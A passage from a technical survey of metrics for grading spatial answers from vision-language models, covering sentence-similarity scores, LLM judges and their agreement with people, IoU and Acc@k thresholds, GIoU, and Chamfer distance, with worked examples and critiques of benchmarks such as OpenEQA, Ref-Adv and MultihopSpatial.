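On the 2015 captioning contest, SPICE correlated at 0.88 with the share of captions that people rated at least as good as a human caption, compared with 0.43 for CIDEr. Correctness matters more in spatial tests, and SPICE's correlation with it was only slightly higher than the other metrics', at 0.89 compared with 0.86 for METEOR and 0.81 for CIDEr. With only 16 data points, chance could explain a lead that small.

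### Sentence similarity

Sentence similarity metrics use a neural network called an encoder to turn each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Encoders learn to place texts with similar meanings close together, so two sentences can score high without sharing many words.

The simplest encoder averages the vectors of the individual words. If all word vectors have length 1 and those of different words are at right angles, we can calculate the scores by hand. The reference contains "the" three times and six other words once, so the squared length of its summed vector is 3² + 6 = 15. The direction swap replaces one of those six words, which lowers the dot product to 14 and gives a cosine of 14/15, or 0.93.

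| Prediction | True? | Averaged word vectors | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| the chair is to the right of the table | No | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| the table is to the left of the chair | No | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| the table is to the right of the chair | Yes | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| the chair is left of the table | Yes | 0.95 | 1.00 |

(The last SPICE score assumes that the parser treats "left of" and "to the left of" as the same relation.)

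Averaging ignores word order, so exchanging the chair and the table gives a perfect score. The direction swap and the true converse always get the same score, because they contain the same words. Real word vectors tend to place "left" near "right", since the two words occur in similar contexts. If the cosine similarity of their vectors is 0.7, both sentences' scores rise to 0.98.

Newer encoders such as Sentence-BERT and SimCSE process all the words together, so word order can change the vector. The size of the change depends on the encoder's training, and no formula predicts it. A quick check is to score the four sentences in the table. If either false sentence scores above either true one, the encoder is a poor choice for grading directions.

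Liang and colleagues report scores from both encoders alongside GPT-4's grades for eleven models' captions of single 3D objects. All three measures put the same models in the first three places and the last two. The other six are hard to separate by similarity. Their Sentence-BERT scores range from 47.3 to 48.7, while their GPT-4 grades range from 40.4 to 46.1. GreenPLM has the highest Sentence-BERT score of the six but the fourth-highest grade. Like the paper's comparison with BLEU, this one doesn't test directions.

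### From a grade to a score

A judge model receives the question, the reference, the prediction and grading instructions. It can in principle work out that "the table is to the right of the chair" means the same as the reference and that the direction swap contradicts it. Its grade can't be calculated in advance, so only tests can show how often it gets this right.

Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues (2024), in *OpenEQA*, use a judge for 1,636 open questions about scanned homes and offices. The judge gives each answer a grade M from 1 to 5, and the benchmark converts the grades into a percentage:

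Score = 100 × average of (M − 1)/4

Grades of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are therefore worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Four answers with grades of 5, 5, 3 and 1 score 62.5%. Dividing M by 5 without first subtracting 1 would give 20% to a model whose answers are all completely wrong.

The supplement to *OpenEQA* (2024) prints the judge's full prompt, in which a 5 means a perfect match and a 1 means "completely different". If the correct answer is "to the left of the table", then "to the right of the table" is not completely different, since it names the correct landmark. None of the prompt's three worked examples shows a reversed direction, so a judge could reasonably give this answer a 2 or a 3. If the judge always gives reversed directions a 3, a model that gets every direction backwards scores 50%, and one that picks left or right at random scores 75%. If answers were graded only 0 or 1, these models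 would score 0% and 50%.

Judges and people disagree most about partial credit, at least outside spatial tests. In *AuthTrace* (2026), one person regraded 200 answers on a scale from 0 to 3, and the disagreements were mainly about whether an answer deserved a 1 or a 2. In *HotelQuEST* (2026), which used a scale from 1 to 5, most disagreement was over borderline or partly correct answers. An answer that names the right landmark but reverses the direction is likely to fall into this middle range.

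An average grade of 50% can mean that half the answers are perfect and the rest score zero, or that all of them are mediocre, so it is not the same as accuracy. Liang and colleagues report their model's result of 53.45 on open-ended questions about scenes as a GPT-4 score in one table and as accuracy in another.

When a system declines to answer an OpenEQA question, the benchmark substitutes a guess from a blind model, so some of the score may not come from the system under test. One system, in which GPT-4 reads a list of objects and their positions, scores 36.5% with these guesses and 18.5% without them. Blind GPT-4 alone scores 33.5%.

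### Agreement with people on spatial answers

Wasi and colleagues give the most detailed figures for spatial questions. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks each answer 0 or 1, and its 88% agreement with the majority of three people, on 240 answers, includes some agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Given how often the judge and the people marked answers correct, they would have agreed about 54% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.54) / 0.46, or 0.74. The results vary a lot by type of question:

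| Type of question | Judge matches majority | Kappa, judge and majority | Kappa among the three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D geometry | 100% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Navigation | 93% | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Relative positioning | 92% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Depth and occlusion | 91% | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Orientation | 81% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Size and scale | 71% | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Wasi and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement in the last two rows to the questions being complex and subjective. That explanation fits orientation, where people also disagreed with each other, but it doesn't fit size and scale, where the judge's average kappa with the individual graders is 0.56, compared with 0.70 among the graders themselves.

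These rows are based on small samples. The paper describes the set as balanced, which would mean 40 answers per category, but the 71.4% reported for size and scale can't come from 40 answers. It could come from 10 of 14 or 30 of 42, so the margin of error for that row is probably 14 points or more.

The 92% for relative positioning is encouraging because that category includes questions about left and right. But the category also covers which object is nearest, what stands between two others and how things line up, and the judge graded ordinary model answers rather than pairs that differ only in direction. A more direct test would reverse the direction word in correct answers and count how many the judge still accepts.

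Even a judge that is right 90% of the time distorts scores. If it passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, a model with a true accuracy of 20% scores 26%, and one with 40% scores 42%. The weaker model gains more, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16.

In *OpenEQA*, four people graded 300 answers using instructions similar to those given to GPT-4, the judge. The rank correlation between their grades and GPT-4's was 0.91, about as high as between the people. A third of the answers came from a blind model and a third from humans, and mixing very weak and very strong answers makes a high correlation easier to reach. However, the correlation was still 0.88 on 100 answers from GPT-4V alone.

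That figure covers all seven of the benchmark's question types, including ones about colours and whether doors are open, with no separate result for spatial questions. The people and the judge followed similar instructions, so they could agree with each other while both grading answers that reverse a direction too generously.

Mallahnezhad and colleagues review 28 training projects, four of which use a judge to decide whether an answer has the right meaning. The review's table of evaluation practices records whether each project measured human performance on the task but has no column for agreement between the judge and people.

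### A judge that can't see the room

The judges in both benchmarks receive only text. Suppose the question is where the lamp is in our living room, and the reference is "behind the table". "Near the window" is also true, but "next to the bookcase" is false because the room has no bookcase. The judge cannot tell which of these two answers is true, so a strict judge fails both and a lenient one may pass both.

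Majumdar and colleagues reduce this problem by collecting five reference answers for every question about where something is. Their example is a toaster that is both to the right of the stove and to the left of the fridge. The judge accepts a match with any of the five, but a true answer that isn't among them can still be marked wrong.

Long answers are harder to judge. Wasi and colleagues ask models for two to four sentences, which gives a model several chances to include the reference answer among other statements. For example, "The lamp is behind the table, next to the bookcase" contains the right answer and a false detail that the judge can't check. Neither study reports agreement separately for short and long answers, so their results don't show whether the judges give long answers higher scores.

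A judge also can't correct for questions that are easy to guess. On OpenEQA's spatial questions, GPT-4V scores 33.6% with video frames, and GPT-4 scores 31.4% with no visual input.

### Changing the judge or the prompt

Agreement with human grades depends heavily on the judge. On the 100 GPT-4V answers, GPT-4's grades had a correlation of 0.88 with people's, compared with 0.61 for GPT-3.5 and 0.63 for LLaMA 2. (The text of *OpenEQA* gives 0.66 and 0.68 for these two judges, but according to its table those are their correlations with GPT-4.) Newer judges may well do better, but grades from different judges still shouldn't appear in the same column of a results table.

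Small changes to the prompt had less effect. Majumdar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a different role, changed the definition of a 5 and varied the randomness of its output. The grades from any two versions correlated at 0.95 or higher.

However, a correlation only shows that the answers stay in roughly the same order. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) points out that a judge can correlate perfectly with people and still be consistently too harsh or too lenient. If a new prompt raised every grade below 5 by one point, the order would hardly change, but the benchmark score could rise by up to 25 points.

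A high overall correlation can also hide a large error for one model. In *FindLink* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning, people and a judge graded 12 systems, and their average grades for each system have a correlation of 0.96. Yet people gave one system, Hunyuan-7B, an average of 3.48 out of 5, while the judge gave it 2.25.

Grades for the same model can also differ within a single paper. Liang and colleagues report a GPT-4 grade of 50.8 for their own model's captions in two tables, but PointLLM's grade is 44.3 in one and between 40 and 41 in the other. Their model's lead is therefore about 6.5 points in the first table and about 10 in the second. The tables may use different captions or separate runs of the judge.

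*CUS-QA* (2025), which tests local knowledge, found that its judge tended to misgrade the same questions for different models, sometimes passing wrong answers and sometimes failing right ones. Testing more models doesn't average these errors out, but an evaluator who finds the questions by hand can correct their reference answers once for all models. The judge still agreed with people more closely than word-overlap scores did, especially on questions about images.

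### Giving the judge less to decide

Judges are more reliable when the task is narrow. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), judges checked free-form answers against references, and their agreement with people reached a kappa of 0.93 on TriviaQA. Liang and colleagues similarly use GPT-4 in object recognition, only to decide whether the predicted name means the same as the label. Extracting object names from captions is also a narrow task, and it worked well for the P3-VLM researchers.

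The same approach could work for directions. A language model would extract the object, relation and landmark from each answer, and a program would compare them with the reference. A fixed rule could convert (table, right of, chair) into (chair, left of, table), so the program would accept the true converse and reject the direction swap, without giving partial credit for naming the right furniture. If the benchmark also stores the objects' positions and the viewpoint, the program could check the relation against them and accept true answers that the references leave out. People would still need to check a sample of the extractions, because a model that swaps the object and the landmark would reverse the meaning of a correct answer.

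## Intersection over union

When the answer is a box, a program can compare it with the reference directly, without matching words or using a judge model. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the space that the two regions share by the space they cover together:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A is the prediction and B is the reference. The denominator equals |A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|. Identical regions score 1.

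### Boxes, masks and voxels

The formula works for any kind of region. It uses area for 2D boxes and volume for 3D boxes. For masks, which mark the exact pixels of an object, it uses the number of pixels, and for voxels, the small cubes of a 3D grid, it uses the number of voxels. For example, if a 2D reference box is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and a predicted box of the same size lies 20 pixels too far right, the boxes share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000 together, so the IoU is 0.67.

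With voxels, IoU depends on the voxel size. If a tabletop is one 5 cm voxel thick and the prediction is one voxel too high, the IoU is 0. With 10 cm voxels, the true and predicted tabletops might fall in the same layer, giving an IoU of 1.

Some 3D boxes have sides parallel to the axes of the scan, and others are aligned with the object. If a table of 2 by 1 metres stands at 45 degrees to the axes, a box aligned with the table covers 2 square metres of floor, while the smallest box parallel to the axes covers 4.5. Both boxes are correct, but their IoU is only 0.44, so predictions and references need to follow the same convention.

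### Acc@0.25 and Acc@0.5

Acc@k is the share of predictions whose IoU with the reference is at least k. If five predictions have IoUs of 0.90, 0.55, 0.48, 0.30 and 0, Acc@0.25 is 80%, Acc@0.5 is 40%, and the mean IoU is 0.45.

Benchmarks on photographs usually report Acc@0.5, while ScanRefer and other 3D tests add Acc@0.25. One reason for the lower threshold is that errors multiply across dimensions. If the predicted box has the right size but is off by a fraction s of its side along every axis, the boxes share (1 − s)² of their area in 2D and (1 − s)³ of their volume in 3D:

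| Shift along every axis | IoU in 2D | IoU in 3D |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.32 | 0.21 |

An IoU threshold of 0.5 allows a shift of 18% per axis in 2D but only 13% in 3D. Allowing 18% in 3D would require a threshold of 0.37. Acc@0.25 allows a shift of 26% in 3D.

The threshold can change the ranking of models. Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, tested several on 1,142 descriptions of objects in photographs. They also combined three of the models, first by averaging their boxes and then by selecting the one box that agreed best with the others:

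| System | Acc@0.5 | Acc@0.75 | Acc@0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Omni-30B | 51.5 | 9.5 | 3.6 |
| GLM-4.6V | 60.0 | 51.4 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 65.1 | 55.3 | 36.3 |
| Three models, boxes averaged | 70.2 | 57.7 | 16.7 |
| Three models, one box selected | 69.8 | 59.2 | 37.2 |

Nemotron finds the right region about half the time but draws loose boxes. Sato and colleagues regard Acc@0.9 as the most informative column, because only a precise box confirms that the model found the described object and not a look-alike. A threshold of 0.9 seems too strict for that purpose, since a precise box around a look-alike already fails at 0.5 unless the two objects' boxes overlap heavily. To reach 0.9, a box can be off by no more than 2.7% per axis, or about 5 pixels for an object 200 pixels wide, and two careful annotators could easily differ by that much.

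### Small and thin objects

IoU measures error relative to the size of the object, much as mean relative accuracy does for distances. A 10 cm shift along one axis gives an IoU of 0.82 for an object 1 metre wide, 0.33 for one 20 cm wide, and 0 for one 10 cm wide.

Thin objects lose just as much IoU if the error is along their short side. A door may be 2 metres high but only 5 cm thick. If a model gets its size exactly right but places it 3 cm too far forward, the IoU is 0.25, although most people would call the answer perfect.

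Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024; not the ScanRefer team), in *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models*, introduced Ref-L4, a set of 45,341 descriptions of objects in photographs, and split the results by object size. Small objects measure less than 128 pixels (the square root of their area) and large ones more than 256. All 24 models had a lower Acc@0.5 on small objects than on medium ones, but by very different amounts:

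| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM-Grounding | 75.1 | 86.4 | 77.9 |
| SPHINX-v2-1k | 65.2 | 84.0 | 88.2 |
| ONE-PEACE | 22.2 | 83.3 | 83.8 |

CogVLM-Grounding loses only 11 points on the same objects, so the formula alone can't explain ONE-PEACE's fall of 61. ONE-PEACE probably fails to find many small objects at all. An evaluator can check this by also counting how often the centre of the predicted box lies inside the reference box, which is a looser test of whether the model found the object.

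### Facing the wrong way

Turning a chair by 180 degrees leaves its box unchanged, so IoU is the same for both orientations. If a model reconstructs the chair in our living room facing away from the table, its box still scores 1, but someone sitting in it would have the lamp on their right instead of their left. A quarter turn does change the box of a long object. If a 2 by 1 metre table is rotated this way about its centre, the IoU is 0.33.

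Very different errors can also produce the same score. *Intersection over Union with smoothing for bounding box regression* (2023) points out that IoU does not depend on how two shapes are aligned, as long as their intersection is equal. A box scores 0.5 if it covers only the top half of a chair, if it has twice the chair's volume and encloses it completely, or if it is the right size but a third of its width too far left.

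Precision and recall separate some of these cases. Precision is the share of the predicted box that lies inside the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the prediction covers. *Exploring Spatial Language Grounding Through Referring Expressions* (Tumu and Kordjamshidi, 2025) reports both for predictions that came close to the target, on descriptions with one "not". MGA-Net, a model built for this task, had a precision of 54% and a recall of 71%, while the general-purpose LLaVA had 65% and 47%. IoU doesn't show that MGA-Net's boxes tended to include too much and LLaVA's too little.

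### How far off a miss is

Since every miss scores zero, IoU can't distinguish a miss of 1 cm from one of 10 metres. Rezatofighi, Tsoi and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Intersection Over Union*, proposed a repair. Their score, GIoU, uses the smallest box C that encloses both the prediction and the reference, and subtracts the share of C that neither of them fills:

GIoU = IoU − |C \ (A ∪ B)| / |C|

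GIoU ranges from −1 to 1. Here are the results for two boxes that are each 1 metre square:

| Position of the prediction | Distance between centres | IoU | GIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches the reference along one side | 1.0 m | 0 | 0 |
| Touches it at a corner | 1.4 m | 0 | −0.50 |
| Beside it, with a 1 m gap | 2.0 m | 0 | −0.33 |
| Beside it, with an 8 m gap | 9.0 m | 0 | −0.80 |

The score falls as a box moves further away in one direction, but it isn't a consistent measure of distance. The box that touches at a corner is closer than the one with a 1-metre gap but scores lower, because a diagonal arrangement leaves more of C empty.

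GIoU also ignores position when one box lies inside the other. *Distance-IoU Loss* (2019) notes that GIoU then equals plain IoU, because C is the larger box and has no area outside the two boxes. A small box therefore scores the same anywhere inside the reference. The variant in that paper subtracts a term for the distance between the two centres, so the score drops as the small box moves away from the centre of the reference.

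These variants are more common in training than in evaluation. IoU gives a model no indication of which way to move a box that misses the target entirely, while GIoU improves as the box gets closer. *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime* (2023) observes that most work on improving IoU has focused on training. As an evaluation score, GIoU still can't distinguish a badly drawn box from a neat box around the wrong object. A model asked to find a table gets a better score for boxing the ottoman in front of it than for boxing something across the room, although both are the wrong object.

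### Errors in the references

A prediction can also fail because the annotation is wrong. Chen and colleagues checked by hand three older benchmarks that describe objects in COCO photographs, and found errors in 14% of the annotations in RefCOCO, 24% in RefCOCO+ and 5% in RefCOCOg. The errors include misplaced boxes, descriptions that don't fit their target, and typos.

CogVLM-Grounding scores 92.4% on RefCOCO, even though 14% of the annotations are faulty. After Chen and colleagues removed the faulty annotations, its score rose only to 94.6%. These scores imply that its boxes matched the reference on about 79% of the removed annotations, so many of the errors must be harmless, such as a typo in a description that is still clear.

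Some models may also have learned the annotators' mistakes. A version of OFA-Large fine-tuned on RefCOCO beats the ordinary version by 4 points on the clean annotations and, by the same calculation, by about 8 points on the faulty ones. Learning these mistakes would slightly raise the scores of models trained on the benchmark, while the faulty annotations would slightly lower the scores of other models.

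*Interpretable Zero-shot Referring Expression Comprehension with Query-driven Scene Graphs* (2026) cites these error rates to explain part of its performance ceiling. Cleaning the data added 1.6 to 3.1 points for the models Chen and colleagues tested, so label errors can't explain a much larger shortfall. The problem may be worse in 3D, where people picked the intended object for only 69% of a sample of ScanRefer descriptions.

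### Finding the object without the relation

A correct box doesn't prove that a model followed the spatial part of a description. If a picture contains only one chair, a model can locate "the chair to the left of the table" just by finding a chair.

Tumu and Kordjamshidi measured this with CopsRef, a set of long descriptions, 90% of which contain a spatial relation. They gave one detector, OWL-ViT, only the category of the target, such as "chair". It still reached an Acc@0.5 of 56.3%, compared with 70.9% for Grounding DINO, the best of the models given the full description. LLaVA, also given the full description, scored 35.0%.

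| Relations in the description | Descriptions | Category only | Grounding DINO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,202 | 67.8 | 73.9 | 6.1 |
| One | 3,787 | 60.5 | 73.9 | 13.4 |
| Two | 7,417 | 52.4 | 69.0 | 16.6 |
| Three | 180 | 55.0 | 67.8 | 12.8 |

The gap is wider for descriptions with relations, which suggests that Grounding DINO uses the relations to some extent. But the two detectors differ in other ways, and the full descriptions also mention colours and other attributes. Running Grounding DINO on the category alone would be a cleaner comparison.

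Results for a type of relation are less reliable when few descriptions use it. Tumu and Kordjamshidi conclude that all models struggle with directional relations such as "falling off" and "through". Only 29 descriptions have one of these as their sole relation, so Grounding DINO's score of 65.5% on them has a margin of error of about 17 points. Its score of 69.1% on relations such as "to the left", "above" and "behind" is more reliable because it covers 2,361 descriptions. On relations such as "in" and "on", it scores 83.0%.

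The position of a wrong box can show what a model missed, but IoU discards that information. One description in CopsRef refers to a large branch to the right of a log that is behind a large bear. MGA-Net and LLaVA boxed the log, and Grounding DINO boxed the bear. All three answers count as wrong, although the log is only one relation away from the branch in the description.

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ref-Adv*, tried to build a test without such shortcuts. Every picture has at least three objects of the target's category, including a "hard distractor" that fits part of the description. They compared it with RefCOCO by damaging the descriptions in three ways. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-72B at a threshold of 0.5:

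| Description | RefCOCO | Ref-Adv |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7 | 58.3 |
| One detail removed | 88.0 | 51.9 |
| Words in random order | 82.8 | 41.5 |
| Only "the one" | 35.1 | 21.4 |

On RefCOCO, the model finds the target a third of the time when given no description, perhaps because annotators tended to choose prominent objects. The high score with shuffled words is less worrying than it looks, since "left man" and "man left" mean the same thing. Word order matters more in longer descriptions.

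Dong and colleagues conclude from the second row that Ref-Adv has far fewer shortcuts. But removing a detail lowers the score by 6.4 points on Ref-Adv and 4.7 on RefCOCO, which isn't a large difference. The model still finds the target in most of the cases it got right before, so many details in Ref-Adv must be unnecessary too.

### A right answer and a right box

Some benchmarks ask a question and also require a box around the object the answer refers to. The model gets credit only if both the answer and the box are right. Scan2Cap applies the same idea to captions, and Beacon3D compares answers and objects afterward.

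*MultihopSpatial* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, March 2026; not the frame-of-reference team) is a large test of this kind. It has 4,500 questions about 3,563 photographs, and each question has four options and a reference box. Ten trained annotators wrote the questions and drew the boxes, and other people checked them in three rounds. A question combines up to three conditions, or hops: an attribute, a position and a comparison. "Which round object in front of the man is farthest away?" would have all three. Half of the questions take an outside observer's view, and half take that of a person in the scene.

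The joint score, Acc@50IoU, counts a question as correct if the option is right and the box has an IoU of at least 0.5. The last column below is calculated from the two scores before it.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and box | Share of right answers with a good box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 64.7 | 40.6 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 57.9 | 11.5 | 20% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 57.2 | 40.2 | 70% |
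| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 46.8 | 37.4 | 80% |
| Claude-Opus-4.5 | 45.1 | 3.2 | 7% |
| Molmo2-8B | 41.8 | 0.3 | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 37.8 | 31.0 | 82% |

On average across the 37 models, 59% of correct answers came without a good box. Lee and colleagues interpret these answers as the result of shortcuts, and write that the models with the highest rates of them lack any spatial understanding.

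The design of the questions makes that hard to accept. Each option names one object that people can recognize by its appearance, such as "bald man" or "penguin doll". Once a model has chosen "bald man", it can find a bald man in the picture without using the spatial relation. The box therefore tests object detection more than the reasoning behind the answer. For the same reason, the joint score doesn't remove lucky guesses, although Lee and colleagues suggest it does. A model that picked options at random and boxed its choice perfectly would score 25% on both measures.

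### Trouble with space or with coordinates

If the missing boxes reflected poor spatial reasoning, they should be rarer on easy questions. Here is the share of right answers with a good box for the easiest group, with one hop and an outside view, and for the hardest, with three hops and the view of a person in the scene:

| Model | Right answers, easiest | Good box, easiest | Right answers, hardest | Good box, hardest |
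|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 88.4 | 70% | 39.7 | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 70.3 | 81% | 15.5 | 70% |
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 76.4 | 15% | 36.1 | 24% |
| Claude-Opus-4.5 | 61.1 | 5% | 25.7 | 8% |

Boxes from Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-VL get worse as the questions get harder, but those from GPT-5.2-Thinking and Claude-Opus-4.5 are poor throughout and no better on the easiest questions. GPT-5.2-Thinking answers three quarters of the easiest questions correctly, far above chance, so it almost certainly identifies the relation in most of them. More likely, it can't write accurate coordinates. If it boxed the objects it names as reliably as the small Qwen3-VL-4B does, its joint score would be about 47%, higher than Gemini-3-Pro's.

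In an example from the paper's appendix, a GPT model and Gemini-3-Flash both chose the penguin doll, but the IoU of their boxes is only 0.24. One box has more than four times the area of the other, so no reference box could reach an IoU of 0.5 with both.

Part of the trouble may come from the coordinate format. Lee and colleagues asked every model for coordinates between 0 and 1, but models learn different conventions in training. *ExpVG* (2025) gives the example of a box that runs from pixel 32 to pixel 320 on both axes of a 640 × 640 pixel image. On a 0 to 1 scale, the box runs from 0.05 to 0.5. A model that uses a 0 to 1,000 scale would write 50 and 500, and a program that read those numbers as pixels would give this perfect answer an IoU of 0.34.

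Other researchers adapt the prompt to each model. *Robix* (2025) does so because the models it compares can't follow a single format for boxes, and Dong and colleagues do the same. Some older models can't produce boxes at all. In *Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (2025), one reply to a request for the coordinates of a young man was "is standing in an elevator".

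Lee and colleagues checked whether their threshold was too strict. They rescored all the models with an IoU threshold of 0.25, and again by whether the centre of the predicted box lies inside the reference box. Molmo2-8B rose from 35th place to 10th on the centre test, so it often finds the right place but draws a bad box. The overall rankings stayed similar, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.91 with the original score, and Lee and colleagues conclude that Acc@50IoU is rarely unfair to a model. But all three scores are computed from the same coordinates, so a model that writes them badly or on the wrong scale would fail all three, and the correlations would still be high.

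*What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence by changing only the form of the answer. A model had to locate coloured squares in a grid of nine cells. It was right 70.8% of the time when it named the cell, 58.3% when it gave coordinates on a normalized scale, and 42.5% when it gave pixel coordinates. When the question supplied the pixel coordinates and asked what was there, accuracy fell by only 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The model therefore had trouble mostly with writing coordinates rather than reading them.

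Dong and colleagues avoided the issue for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by putting numbered marks on the candidate objects, so the models only had to choose a number. GPT-4o reached an Acc@0.5 of 63.7%, the highest of any model on the full Ref-Adv. The earlier GPT-4V had to write its own boxes for Ref-L4 and scored 9.9%. The models and tests differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that writing coordinates was a major obstacle.

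A wrong coordinate scale doesn't explain every low IoU score. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) scored the same answers from Qwen3.5 models on medical images twice, reading the coordinates once as pixels and once on a scale from 0 to 1,000. For the 4B model with step-by-step reasoning, the mean IoU was 4.5% in pixels and 4.6% on the 0 to 1,000 scale. This check needs no new answers from the model, so it could also be run on the stored boxes from MultihopSpatial.

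### Newer models and training

The models in the MultihopSpatial table date from early 2026 or before. On the 1,142 public descriptions from Ref-Adv, the later Qwen3.5 models reach an Acc@0.5 of 67% to 68%, and the 397-billion-parameter version scores less than a percentage point higher than the 27-billion one. At an IoU threshold of 0.9, they score between 33% and 35%.

Training can raise the joint score quickly. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 6,791 similar questions, rewarding it for choosing the right option and for the box's GIoU, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its accuracy rose from 37.8% to 62.9% and its joint score from 31.0% to 53.8%. Most of the gain in joint score came from the higher accuracy, because the share of right answers with a good box rose only from 82% to 86%. In a shorter run, leaving out the box reward lowered the joint score by only 0.7 points.

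The trained model gained 0.2 to 2.8 points on five other spatial tests, so much of the 25-point gain in answers probably reflects familiarity with this type of question. *Spatial Query Execution as Verifiable Rewards for Multi-step Spatial Reasoning* (2026) leaves the trained model out of its main comparison for that reason. The paper's own method, which doesn't rely on the benchmark's training questions, improved the answers of all four models it was applied to. Those models also did better from an outside view than from the view of a person in the scene.

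## Chamfer distance

A box can match its reference perfectly and still contain the wrong shape. Point clouds record the surface itself, and Chamfer distance is the usual way to compare two of them. For each point in the prediction, a program finds the nearest point in the reference and measures the distance between them. It averages these distances, does the same from the reference to the prediction, and adds the two averages. With P for the predicted points and Q for the reference points,

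CD(P, Q) = (1/|P|) × Σ min ‖p − q‖ + (1/|Q|) × Σ min ‖q − p‖

|P| and |Q| are the numbers of points, and each "min" picks the nearest point in the other cloud. Lower is better, and identical clouds score 0.

Suppose four reference points lie along the edge of a table at 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres, and a model predicts three points at 0, 1.2 and 2 metres. The predicted points are 0, 0.2 and 0 metres from their nearest reference points, an average of 0.07 metres. The reference points are 0, 0.2, 0 and 1 metre from their nearest predicted points, an average of 0.30 metres. The Chamfer distance is the sum of the two averages, 0.37 metres.

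Many papers call the first average "accuracy" and the second "completeness", although lower is better for both. *Visibility-Aware Reference Generation for Benchmarking Visual 3D Reconstruction in Vegetation-Rich Environments* (2026) reports both averages and their sum. Separate values are useful because a high completeness value means part of the real surface is missing from the prediction, while a high accuracy value means the model put surface where there is none. In the example, most of the error is in completeness, because the prediction stops a metre short.

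### From coastlines to neural networks

The method began as a way to line up maps with aerial photographs. In *Parametric Correspondence and Chamfer Matching*, Barrow, Tenenbaum and colleagues (1977) projected landmarks such as coastlines from a map onto a photograph and measured the distance from each projected point to the nearest edge in the photograph. "Chamfering" was the procedure that precomputed this distance for every pixel. In a test with 51 points on a coastline, adjusting the assumed camera position reduced the average distance from 25.8 pixels to 0.8. Barrow and colleagues measured only from map to photograph, and noticed that a single isolated edge could match several map points.

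Fan, Su and Guibas (2016), in *A Point Set Generation Network for 3D Object Reconstruction*, introduced the measure for training neural networks. Their model turned a single picture of an object into a cloud of points, typically 1,024. To train it, they needed a measure that was fast to compute, changed smoothly as points moved and tolerated a few outliers. They summed the squared distances in both directions without averaging.

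In their survey *3D Shape Generation*, Caytuiro and Sipiran (2025) describe Chamfer distance as a standard measure of how closely a generated shape matches its reference. They attribute an averaged formula to Fan and colleagues, whose published formula is different.

### One name for several formulas

Recent papers vary just as much in how they compute Chamfer distance. *Self-Supervised Implicit Attention Priors for Point Cloud Reconstruction* (2025) averages squared distances. *LiFlow* (2026), which fills in incomplete laser scans, sums squared distances. *WorldRecon* (2026), which reconstructs scenes with several rooms, averages unsquared distances and halves the total, so the result can be read as a typical error in metres.

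The choice can change which reconstruction scores better. Suppose a scene has 2,000 reference points, 90% of them on a table and 10% on a chair 1 metre away. Reconstruction A has a perfect table but no chair. Reconstruction B has 2,000 points and includes both objects, but is displaced so that every point is 6 cm from its nearest point in the other set.

| Formula | A (no chair) | B (6 cm off) | Better score |
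|---|---|---|---|
| Unsquared, averaged | 0.10 m | 0.12 m | A |
| Unsquared, averaged and halved | 0.05 m | 0.06 m | A |
| Unsquared, summed | 200 m | 240 m | A |
| Squared, averaged | 0.10 m² | 0.0072 m² | B |
| Squared, summed | 200 m² | 14.4 m² | B |
| Unsquared, prediction to reference only | 0 m | 0.06 m | A |
| Unsquared, reference to prediction only | 0.10 m | 0.06 m | B |

Squaring reverses the ranking because 1 metre is about 17 times as long as 6 cm, but its square is 278 times as large. B is the better reconstruction for questions about where things are, since nobody can tell from A that there is a chair, but A is better for measuring the table.

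Reporting both versions gives more information than either alone, because a large gap between the unsquared average and the square root of the squared average means that the error is concentrated in a small share of the points. *SAFT* (2025), which reconstructs fabrics from video, reports both to help identify outliers. For A, the reference-to-prediction average is 0.10 in both versions, but the square root of the squared average is 0.32 metres, about three times the unsquared average. For B, the unsquared average and the square root are both 0.06 metres.

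Labels such as "L1" and "L2" don't reliably identify which formula a paper uses. *RobOralScan* (2026) uses "L2 Chamfer distance" for the averaged, unsquared version, while *Field imaging framework for morphological characterization of aggregates with computer vision* (2026) calls the same formula "L1". Vishwakarma and Moosath (2025), in *Enhanced 3D Shape Analysis via Information Geomerty*, print an unsquared formula but describe it as an average of squared distances.

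*Empir3D* (Turkar, Meshram and colleagues, 2023) has a similar mismatch, but its results show which version it used. One test crops a simulated city block, 40 metres long with about 1.28 million points, to 40% of its length. The missing points are up to 24 metres from the nearest remaining one. If they are evenly spread, their distances add up to about 9 million and their squared distances to about 147 million. The reported score is 159 million, so the paper must have used squared distances.

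### Why it is not a true distance

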